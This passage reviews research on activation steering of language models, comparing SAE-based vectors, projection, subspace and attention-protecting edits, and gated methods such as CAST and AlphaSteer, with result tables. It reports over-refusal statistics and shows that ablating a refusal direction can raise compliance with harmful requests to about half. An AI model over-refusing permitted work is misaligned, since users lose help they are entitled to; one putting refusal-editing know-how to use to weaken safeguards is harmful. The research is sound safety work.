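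One could test the noise explanation by replacing MMᵀ with MMᵀ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Setting λ = 0 gives the pseudoinverse solution, and as λ grows, the solution's direction approaches Mⱼ. If noise is the main problem, some intermediate λ should give a much better vector than the pseudoinverse does, and might give a better one than Mⱼ. Chalnev and colleagues compared only the two extremes, so their result is not evidence that overlap between features rules out a more selective vector.

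Another of their experiments suggests that overlap among the plain decoder vectors did not make them weak. They computed the single rotation of activation space that best turns decoder vectors into the corresponding columns of M, applied it to the decoder vectors, and subtracted the same correction for b. The resulting vectors averaged 0.312, compared with 0.129 for the plain decoder vectors. A rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors overlapped as much as the originals, and the shared correction probably made them overlap more. The gain must come from the new directions, which have a better effect on later layers, or from the correction.

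Oddly, the correction itself can raise the coherence score. In SAE-TS, coherence rose from 0.64 without steering to about 0.71 at low strengths, then fell at higher ones. Steering with the correction alone also raised it, to 0.72, while random vectors did not. But at a strength of 100, almost every text steered with the correction alone contained a proper noun, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may simply rate text with names in it as more coherent.

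### Filtering a difference in means

With SAE-TS, someone has to pick the target feature. Another approach starts from a difference in means, which requires only examples, and uses an SAE to remove irrelevant features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that running the steering vector through the SAE's encoder, the obvious way to find these features, gives a misleading answer.

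They used a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder gave its highest values to feature 4888 (95.0) and feature 15603 (36.3). When they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features, the same two came first, with values of 89.1 and 35.9. An encoder adds a constant to each feature before it applies its threshold. Steering vectors are much smaller in magnitude than ordinary activations, so these constants outweighed the vector's own contribution.

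Making the vector longer does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the text, and the encoder's constant of 86.2 cancels it. Subtracting one average from another removes this shared component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the constant.

An SAE also can't give features negative values, which it would need to represent the difference between two groups of examples. Of the features that were active on either group, 51.2% were more active on the examples without corrigibility. The steering vector should lower these features, but the encoder gives them a value of zero. The encoder can also give a positive value to the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was active on the examples without corrigibility, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either group, but the encoder gave it a positive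 value because its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004 (cosine −0.82).

Mayne and colleagues add that both readings could be right in different contexts. The vector would lower feature 14004 in an activation that contains it, but might raise feature 3517 in one that lacks 14004. They did not test this, but if it is correct, the side effects of a fixed steering vector depend on the input it is added to.

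They suggest encoding the activations of both groups first and subtracting afterwards. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the difference between the encoded features can be negative. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, FGAA, that subtracts in this order. FGAA then removes features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. It keeps the few features with the largest remaining differences and uses the map M from SAE-TS to build a steering vector that targets all of them in proportion to those differences.

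Soo and colleagues reused the maps and nine topics from Chalnev and colleagues and reran the earlier methods, so their study is a partial replication. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, Chalnev and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Soo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Chalnev and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Soo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
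| Difference in means | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | not tested | 0.470 | not tested | 0.398 |

The earlier results held up well. FGAA was the best method for eight of the nine topics on the smaller model, but for only four on the larger one. It also had a tuning advantage. For each topic, Soo and colleagues tried keeping one to eight features and used the number that scored best on that same topic, whereas SAE-TS always used one hand-picked target.

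They kept only positive differences, because including negative ones often made steering worse. For the topic of praise, the positive features concerned encouragement, good wishes and enthusiasm, but the negative ones ranged from crime to sarcasm to possessive pronouns. Lowering all of these could easily disturb ordinary writing. This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that about half of a steering vector's content is negative, but both results can hold if much of that negative content comes from incidental differences between the contrasting examples. A selective edit should then leave it out, even though a faithful description of the vector has to include it.

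*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) filters the activations instead of the finished vector. The method encodes each example's activation with the SAE, keeps the k features that differ most between the two groups, sets the rest to zero and decodes. It also adds back the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the filter can remove only unrelated content that the SAE represents. The steering vector is then the difference in means, as usual.

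The test on Llama 3.1 8B covered six behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, with 50 open-ended questions each. The plain difference in means raised the share of answers with the desired behaviour by an average of 19.7 percentage points. With filtering, the average rise was between 19.0 and 23.3 points, depending on k. Choosing the best k separately for each behaviour gives 25.7 points, but some of that rise is luck, because a single answer changes a behaviour's score by 2 points.

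Filtering did not help linear probes, which are classifiers whose weights can serve as steering vectors. Their average rise was 17.3 points without the filter and 12.3 to 16.3 points with it. Zhao and colleagues found that steering success generally fell as they amplified the features they had discarded. This supports the idea that irrelevant features weaken a vector, but they did not test whether these features cause side effects.

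Ranking features by how much they differ between two groups is also a crude way to choose them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) took the 100 top-ranked features for a task and replaced the lower half with random picks from the next 100 or so. Some of these sets steered better than the original 100. One reason is that an SAE often splits a concept over several similar features, and only some of them rank highly. Adding features similar to the top ones helped a little. With features ranked by difference in means, the success rate for making Llama 2 7B less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%, but on Gemma 2 2B it stayed at 73.8%.

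*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, a 2026 paper, trains an SAE on steering vectors themselves, which avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found. The decoder has no added constant, and the method does not subtract an average from the vectors first, so each reconstructed steering vector is a sum of a few learned directions with positive weights. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this one can show that a vector lowers a feature, because it can learn a separate direction for the decrease. Existing labels for features of the model's activations don't apply to the learned directions, so someone has to work out what each one means.

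### Fluency and capabilities

Loss of fluency is the side effect these studies measure most often, and its size varies between SAE methods. In Liu and colleagues' tests of sentiment on Llama 2 7B, steering with a plain difference in means succeeded 45.0% of the time, with a fluency score of 4.37. Building the vector from the SAE features with the largest differences in means raised success to 59.7% but lowered fluency to 3.98. Because success rose while fluency fell, that comparison alone doesn't show which vector is more selective. Choosing SAE features by how much information they carry about the behaviour gave 65.6% success and a fluency score of 4.26, both higher than when features were chosen by differences in means.

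*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) limits side effects while building the steering vector. The method compares how often each SAE feature is active in the target text and in a broader reference collection. It adds features to the vector one at a time, choosing the one that should bring the model's feature frequencies closest to those of the target. It rejects any feature whose predicted shift away from the reference collection exceeds a fixed limit. This limit applies to each new feature, so it does not cap the total shift caused by the finished vector.

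Morise tried to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, Morise compared methods only at settings where a judge gave the questions at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency and format. This is close to the matched comparison that a test of selectivity needs, though it matches the side effect instead of the target effect. At layer 31, the new vectors produced the right kind of question an average of 94.6% of the time, against 88.4% for Morise's reimplementation of Zhao and colleagues' filter and 82.0% for prompting. At layer 20, the two steering methods were almost level, at 86.5% and 85.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method did better on most kinds of question, but on questions about scope it reached 49.5% and the filter 72.5%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the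 results do not isolate the effect of the budget. The reference collection in the main experiment consisted of questions of all seven kinds, so the budget guarded against unusual questions more than against unusual text.

A steered model can write fluent text even when it has lost knowledge or reasoning ability. Soo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B for this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and on a harder version of MMLU. For all four methods in the table, accuracy stayed close to normal at steering strengths below 50 and dropped sharply between 50 and 150. Perplexity began to rise noticeably at a strength of about 40.

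The best topic scores came from stronger edits than that. On the same model, FGAA's best strength for the topic of love was 80, and SAE-TS's best strength for London was 100. Soo and colleagues ran the multiple-choice tests with vectors for other topics, but the decline was similar enough across methods to suggest that the best settings in the topic tests also removed some of the model's knowledge. The multiple-choice tests compared the methods at equal strength instead of equal topic scores, so they do not show which method is the most selective.

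## Can an edit avoid the directions that other behaviour depends on?

A steering vector only has to change one behaviour, but it has thousands of dimensions. Suppose the target effect depends only on the vector's dot product with one direction, g. Then adding anything orthogonal to g to the vector does not change the target effect. In a 4,096-dimensional space, this leaves 4,095 dimensions free, and choosing the vector's components in them carefully might reduce side effects.

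### Many vectors with the same target effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested how much a steering vector's effect changes when its direction changes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, using differences in means. They then added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector, and scored the trait again on 100 prompts. The scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference. A vector that steers well is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the trait along exactly that direction.

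Their explanation uses the matrix J, which records how much each output logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) changes per unit change in each number of the activation. A small push αv changes the logits by about αJv. If J sends a vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Adding v₀ therefore doesn't make an edit more selective, because it changes neither the target behaviour nor anything else in that output. A more selective edit needs vectors that change the side effects without changing the target effect.

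The random vectors in the experiment may have been of this useful kind. In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as the steering vector and measured the logits. Adding it moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering had. Part of that movement may be a uniform shift of all the logits, which changes no probabilities, but the outputs clearly differed. So two vectors can get nearly equal politeness scores and still differ in their side effects, which the study did not measure.

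Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that adding an orthogonal vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71, because two orthogonal vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart. The ratios for Qwen, 0.67 to 0.73, are about what we would expect if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. The ratios for Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, are lower and harder to explain this way.

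High dimension also explains much of the first result. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector is almost orthogonal to g, so adding it should barely change the target effect. For the same reason, it should barely change any other single readout, so picking vectors at random is a poor way to remove a particular side effect. The choice has to use some information about what else the model represents.

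### Finding the least damaging edit

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* treats this choice as an optimisation problem and calls its method COAST. Let h be an activation rescaled to length 1, d the target direction, also of length 1, and x the edited activation. Among all x of length 1 that have a chosen alignment c with the target (d·x = c), COAST looks for the one that changes the other features' readouts least from their values at h.

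The readout of a feature with direction f changes by f·(x − h). The average squared change over all features is

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. For a push along a single feature, this is the same kind of quantity as the bound that Miller and colleagues derived, with an average in place of a sum.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST replaces Σ with the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. Since each h is a weighted sum of feature directions, this average gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active. It also includes terms for features that tend to be active together.

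In some cases the best x is a rotation of h towards d, known as spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp. To see why, split the change x − h into a part along d and a part orthogonal to it. The component along d is c − d·h, which is the same for every allowed x. The orthogonal part is ru − h⊥, where h⊥ = h − (d·h)d, r = √(1 − c²), and u is a unit vector orthogonal to d, so the allowed choices of x differ only in u.

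Now suppose that the other features are orthogonal to d but could point in any such direction. The worst-affected feature would point along the orthogonal change itself, so its readout would change by the length of ru − h⊥. That length is smallest when u points the same way as h⊥, which gives

x = cd + r h⊥/‖h⊥‖

This x lies in the plane of h and d, so the edit is a rotation.

If each feature may overlap with d by up to some small ε, the largest possible change in a readout is the maximum, over overlaps a from 0 to ε, of

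a|c − d·h| + √(1 − a²) ‖ru − h⊥‖

The first term is interference that comes with the target effect. It is the same for every allowed x, so no choice of x can remove it. The second term is smallest for the same u as before, so the answer is still the rotation.

This argument is about the worst case over every direction a feature might have. The rotation is also best if the features are spread evenly over all directions, since Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. But real features could all be nearly orthogonal to d and still cluster in a few directions, and a detour may then do less damage.

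A three-dimensional example with an exaggerated overlap shows how a detour works. Let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and c = 0.6. Rotation gives x = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which raises a feature along f = (0.6, 0, 0.8) by 0.36 and lowers the readout along h by 0.2. The detour x = (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) has the same length and the same alignment with d, but it leaves the feature along f unchanged because the third coordinate cancels the rise. However, it lowers the readout along h by 0.34. If the two features count equally, the detour is better, because its total squared change is about 0.11, compared with 0.17 for rotation.

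### Where COAST's gain comes from

The experiments tested refusal steering on four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with simple addition. COAST and Slerp were nearly tied. Averaged over steering strengths, they differed by at most 2.1 points in steering success and about 0.3 points in accuracy, and COAST was not ahead on every model.

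The gain over addition must therefore come mostly from what COAST and Slerp share, and very little from the weights in Σ. Both keep the activation's length. Adding a multiple of d and then rescaling to the original length gives a point in the plane of h and d, as Slerp does, so Slerp and addition don't differ in the direction of the edit.

COAST and Slerp also adjust the edit to each token. They set the alignment c by multiplying the size of the token's existing alignment with d by a chosen number between −1 and 1. The edit can therefore shrink, remove or reverse that alignment, but cannot increase its magnitude. When the chosen number is 0, Slerp is directional ablation followed by rescaling. The study describes no token-by-token adjustment for addition, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of keeping the length from that of editing some tokens less.

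The tie is also a weak test of Σ, because COAST took only one step downhill from the Slerp point. The step size was 0.3, and Σ was scaled so that its largest eigenvalue was 1. Along a direction where the eigenvalue is 0.01, this step undoes only about 0.6% of the change. So COAST as tested was Slerp with a correction along the most heavily weighted directions. An exact solution exists, but the experiments did not use it.

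*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* supports its measure of damage by reporting that, on Qwen2.5 14B, average damage and accuracy correlated at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The points came from addition and COAST at many strengths, and stronger edits both raise the measured damage and lower accuracy. For simple addition at strength α, the damage is α²dᵀΣd. At any one layer dᵀΣd is constant, so changing Σ rescales the damage without affecting the correlation. Suppose strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 gave accuracies of 70%, 68%, 63% and 55%. Accuracy would then correlate with damage at −0.996 whatever Σ was. A real test of the measure would hold the strength fixed and check whether edits with less measured damage preserve more accuracy.

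The weights are also doubtful because COAST gives little weight to changes in directions where ordinary activations vary little. A push in those directions most quickly takes an activation outside its usual range. Suppose activations centre on zero with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. COAST gives a 1-unit push a weight of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second, but that push is 0.1 standard deviations along the first and 10 along the second. An edit designed to limit interference would therefore use the second direction, while one designed to stay in the usual range would use the first.

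### Projecting out a protected direction

If the side effect is known in advance, protecting one direction is enough to avoid it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. They computed one difference-in-means direction for false refusals, w, and another for justified refusals, v. Ablating w in Llama 2 7B removed nearly all the false refusals, but it also raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from about 2% to almost half.

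They therefore subtracted from w its component along v:

w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

with v rescaled to length 1. When λ = 1, w′ is orthogonal to v, so ablating w′ leaves an activation's component along v exactly as it was. Compliance with harmful requests then stayed at about 3%. The model accepted 66% of a difficult set of harmless requests, compared with 15% before any edit and 100% after ablating the unprotected w. Protecting justified refusals thus gave up about 40% of the improvement.

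Lower values of λ protect v less and remove more refusals of both kinds. Wang and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.8 and 1 for three of the models. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests stayed low even as λ fell, which suggests that the two vectors were already well separated.

Some of the improvement could come from using a vector from a different layer, rather than from the projection itself. Wang and colleagues computed candidate vectors at many layers and token positions and chose the most effective one after the projection. In Llama 3 8B, the best candidates for false refusal moved to about layer 24 as λ rose, while those for justified refusal were at layer 13. They also discarded candidates that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities, which helps to explain why scores on two general knowledge and science benchmarks fell by at most 1.1 points.

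Projection removes more of w when w and v overlap more, which is also when the two behaviours are hardest to separate. If w and v have a cosine of 0.3, w′ keeps 95% of the length of w. At a cosine of 0.9 it keeps only 44%, and a later layer that reads the behaviour along w loses most of the signal.

One can protect several directions by subtracting the edit's components along all of them. Researchers who steer several traits at once use a similar subtraction to keep the trait vectors from overlapping. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, protecting 100 random directions would shorten a typical edit vector by only about 1%, but an edit orthogonal to 4,096 independent directions has to be zero. A model that uses superposition may therefore have too many features to protect them all exactly, in which case someone has to choose which ones to protect.

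### Confining an edit to a small subspace

The opposite approach is to list the directions that an edit may use. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to refusals caused by emotion. Qwen3 8B refused 23% of harmless requests that began with a statement of distress, and 6% of the same requests with a calm opening. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 21% and 17%.

The method trains a linear classifier to find a refusal direction, then picks the 32 SAE features whose decoder vectors align most closely with that direction. It averages how much each feature's value changes between the calm and distressed versions of a request. It then decodes these average changes into a vector and subtracts a multiple of that vector at the last input token.

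Miao and colleagues prove that such an edit cannot change any readout orthogonal to the 32 decoder vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, this guarantee covers 4,064 of the 4,096 dimensions. Adding any single vector leaves every readout orthogonal to that vector unchanged, and those readouts fill 4,095 dimensions. The paper's contrast with steering along the full refusal direction, which Miao and colleagues say affects the whole space, is therefore misleading. The effect on other tasks depends on whether the features they need overlap with the vector that the method finally subtracts, which Miao and colleagues acknowledge is an empirical question.

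Their ablation study does not settle the question either. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edit reduced refusals of distressed but harmless requests from 21% to 7%, and MMLU accuracy was 60.3%, slightly above the unedited model's 58.4%. Without the restriction to selected features, refusals fell to under 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 24.1%, about what guessing would give. However, the two edits reduced refusals by very different amounts, and the unrestricted edit might have preserved accuracy too if the researchers had weakened it until refusals rose to 7%. A model that has lost this much ability may also avoid refusing without giving a useful answer.

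The selected edits were also 20 times as large as the emotional shift they were meant to reverse in Llama, and 10 times as large in Qwen. When the edit was the same size as the measured shift, it lowered refusals in Llama from 21.4% to 18.8%, while a random vector of the same length lowered them to 19.5%. The difference was somewhat larger in Qwen, where refusals were 18.0% with the edit and 21.1% with the random vector. The stronger edit in Qwen reduced refusals of harmless requests to 7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.5%, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.5% to 2.1%.

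### Protecting attention

Knowing which part of the model's computation an edit disturbs makes more precise protection possible. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) examined attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. Each attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector kⱼ for each token j it can read from. The score of token j is q·kⱼ/√m, where m is the number of entries in q. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

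Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 1, their weights are 95% and 5%. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but adding 2 to only the second score changes them to 73% and 27%.

Luo and colleagues steered by adding λr to the queries. This changes the gap between the scores of tokens i and j by

λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√m

If r is orthogonal to every difference between keys, attention is unchanged, but the steering also has no effect because it works only by changing attention. Luo and colleagues tested an approximate version of this full protection, adapted from edits designed to have no effect on ordinary inputs. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the steering.

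Their method, SKOP, protects less. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 4,000 ordinary examples and find each head's focus tokens, the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention. The remaining tokens are the tail.
2. Collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens.
3. Find the main directions of these differences, enough to cover 90% of their total squared length, and remove them from r.
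4. Apply the change only in the 20% of heads where r disturbs the gap between focus and tail most per unit of length. The other heads keep the original r.

Steering can then still redistribute attention among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens, but it is much less able to shift attention from focus tokens to tail tokens.

The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B at one fixed strength. The steering score measures how truthful and informative the model's answers are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy is the average over a common-sense test and GSM8K.

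| Edit | Steering score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original r in all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| No steering in the 20% of heads most at risk | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Original direction in those heads, shortened to SKOP's length | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The last two rows are close to the ideal comparison from the discussion of selectivity, because their target effects are almost equal and their vectors are equally long. SKOP still preserves 26 more points of accuracy. Weaker steering cannot explain that gap, so it must come from the directions that SKOP removed.

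In a further test, Luo and colleagues steered only the heads most at risk and split r into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes. Both parts can steer the model, but the removed part lowers accuracy much more. The kept part raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0, compared with 8.4 and 29.1 for the full vector. The removed part raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4. When the removed part was lengthened to match the kept part, it raised the steering score almost as much, but accuracy fell to 28.2%.

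The errors fit the proposed mechanism. On arithmetic problems, a model steered towards power-seeking with the original r sometimes answered that information was missing from the question. In one answer, it wrote that the cost of a pizza was not given, although the question stated it was $15. Such errors appeared in 11 of 100 answers with the original r and in 1 with SKOP. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with the original r and 70% with SKOP. The answers were almost equally power-seeking with both methods (2.50 and 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4).

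SKOP also helped with long inputs, where a model has to find a few relevant tokens among thousands. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from 16,000 tokens of text. Retrieval accuracy was 72.6% with the original query vector and 88.2% with SKOP, compared with 97.8% without steering. The model also got the format right about twice as often with SKOP.

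SKOP still had some side effects. At the strengths that steered best, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 66.6% with SKOP, compared with 75.2% for the unsteered model, though Luo and colleagues used only 100 problems. Adding a difference in means to the residual stream raised truthfulness more than SKOP did, to 76.8 compared with 65.9, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 14%. Extending SKOP's protection to the residual stream would be harder, because an edit there changes the queries, the keys and the information that attention passes on, as well as the input to the layers' other computations.

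## Does it help to steer only on some inputs or at some tokens?

Most inputs don't need the edit. A model that ought to refuse requests for malware needs no push towards refusal when someone asks for a soup recipe, and any change to its answer there is a side effect. Instead of redesigning the steering vector v, one can therefore add a gate, a function g that uses the activation x to set how much of the edit to apply:

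x′ = x + g(x)αv

If g is always 1, this is ordinary steering, and wherever g is 0, the activation is unchanged. Gates differ in how they compute g and in whether they compute it once per prompt or at every token.

### Steering only when a condition holds

In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a gate that is either open or closed. To make a model refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, they took five steps:

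1. Collect prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't. They used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions.
2. Average each prompt's activations over its tokens, subtract the overall mean, and find the direction along which the results vary most. This is the condition vector c, and each layer has its own.
3. Compute the behaviour vector v in the same way, from examples that end in a refusal or in agreement, using only the activations at those endings.
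4. Search for the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison that best separate the two groups of prompts.
5. When a new prompt arrives, compare its activation with c at the chosen layer. If it passes the test, add v from then on. If not, change nothing.

The comparison uses the cosine similarity between x and its projection onto c, which equals |x·c| / (‖x‖‖c‖). In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a nonlinear function. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, they made the comparison at layer 7 of 32, and the gate opened when the similarity was below 0.048.

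They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, no edit | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no edit | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Adding v without the gate raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones because they came from the same collection of everyday instructions that Lee and colleagues had used to build the gate. Another of their experiments suggests that gating works less well when the prompts are more alike. They reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything except one category of prompt, and this worked better for hate speech than for legal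 opinions, which resemble the other categories more closely.

### A strength that is near zero on ordinary prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the threshold with a learned matrix Δ:

x′ = x + λΔx

They wanted Δx to be close to zero for ordinary prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. For the first, they recorded the activations of many ordinary prompts at the last token and found the directions in which these activations have almost no component, called the null space. They then required Δ to ignore everything outside the null space and fitted it by least squares to map harmful activations to r.

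Suppose the ordinary activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and a harmful one is (1, 2, 4). The null space of the ordinary activations is the third axis, so Δ maps each activation to r times a quarter of its third coordinate. Steering therefore adds all of r to the harmful activation and nothing to the ordinary ones. If a new prompt's activation has a third coordinate of 2, steering adds half of r, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

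In a real model, ordinary activations have some component in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components, up to a chosen percentage, as zero. The edit is therefore small on ordinary prompts but seldom exactly zero.

AlphaSteer uses a matrix Δ, but its edit is close to ordinary steering. Since every harmful activation has the same target r, the least-squares solution always has the form Δ = rwᵀ for some vector w. The edit is then λ(w·x)r, which is the usual refusal vector with a strength set by one linear readout, w·x. The null-space constraint applies to w, so it affects how far the edit pushes each input along r but not the direction of the push. Subtracting a protected direction from a steering vector instead changes the direction of the push and applies it to every input.

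Sheng and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also averaged scores from four tests of ordinary use: two on mathematics, one on following instructions and one on answering harmless questions that sound harmful.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted, no edit | Jailbreaks resisted, AlphaSteer | Ordinary use, no edit | Ordinary use, AlphaSteer |
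|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 62.4 |

Adding r to every prompt made Llama resist all the jailbreaks, but its score for ordinary use fell to 29.1.

CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to its gate, which they think misclassified mathematics problems as harmful prompts, but that can't be the whole explanation. A gate that opens by mistake does no more harm than steering on every prompt, and Llama still solved 37% and 65% of the problems when Sheng and colleagues added r to every prompt. The vector or strength they used for CAST must have been more destructive than r.

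### Rare behaviours and false alarms

When few inputs need an edit, most of a gate's edits can be unnecessary even if it rarely opens on inputs that don't need one. Suppose 1% of inputs need the edit, and a gate opens on 95% of those (its recall) and on 2% of the others (its false alarm rate). Out of 10,000 inputs, it opens on 95 of the 100 that need the edit and on 198 of the 9,900 that don't. About two thirds of its edits are therefore unnecessary, but steering without a gate would have made 9,900 unnecessary edits, 50 times as many.

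If the same gate received equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant inputs, only 2% of the inputs it steered would be irrelevant. Lee and colleagues used balanced data like this to choose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of steered inputs that are relevant). On balanced data, the gate with 95% recall and 2% false alarms has an F1 of 0.96, and a stricter gate with 80% recall and 0.2% false alarms has an F1 of 0.89. When only 1% of inputs are relevant, the stricter gate is better, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.48.

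False alarms are also more common on inputs that resemble the relevant ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered in full. Another language model wrote 29 neighbours of each prompt: 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, 5 harmless prompts with the same structure, and 5 harmless prompts that reused its harmful words. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. AdaSteer is another method that adjusts the steering strength according to a signal of harmfulness.

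| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Refusal vector, no gate | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The model refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and the ungated vector, which makes it fair to compare their side effects. With either gated method, it answered many more of the harmless neighbours than with the ungated vector. The gain was larger on Gemma 3 4B, which refused about 87% of harmful prompts with both the ungated vector and AdaSteer. It answered 28.4% of the harmless neighbours with the ungated vector and 86.7% with AdaSteer.

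Even so, CAST made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and that it would otherwise have answered, while Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.07 points. If the gate stays closed on exam questions, the model answers them as it did before, however damaging the edit is. A benchmark like MMLU therefore mainly tests whether the gate stays closed, and it is an easy test because exam questions are so unlike the inputs the gate should open for.

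In all four models, AlphaSteer did better than CAST on both harmful prompts and harmless neighbours, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 to 10.3 points, compared with at most 3.4 for CAST. One likely reason is that AlphaSteer's readout w·x is rarely zero, so it slightly steers exam questions too. In Llama, most of its false refusals were of harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one, and few were due to shared words, so the readout seems to depend on the form of a request as well as its intent.

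### Which tokens to edit

Steering also requires choosing which tokens to edit. ActAdd, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), starts at the first token. Its vectors come from a short text, usually with fewer tokens than the user's prompt, so the edit covers only the beginning of the prompt. Contrastive activation addition adds one vector to every token after the prompt. ReFT, which trains small edits instead of computing them from averages, typically applies them to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt.

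Editing only a few tokens also affects later tokens, because they take in information from the edited ones through attention. ActAdd, for example, made a model worse at predicting null characters, a side effect its developers could not explain.

The same strength also has very different consequences at different positions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the largest multiple of a difference in means that it used at each position:

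| Tokens edited | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |

The limit on edit strength was at least ten times lower for edits to the whole prompt than for edits to the whole answer. This may be because every output token can attend to all the edited prompt tokens at once. The limits describe the range of strengths in the experiments and don't measure selectivity, but they show why comparing positions at equal strength would be unfair.

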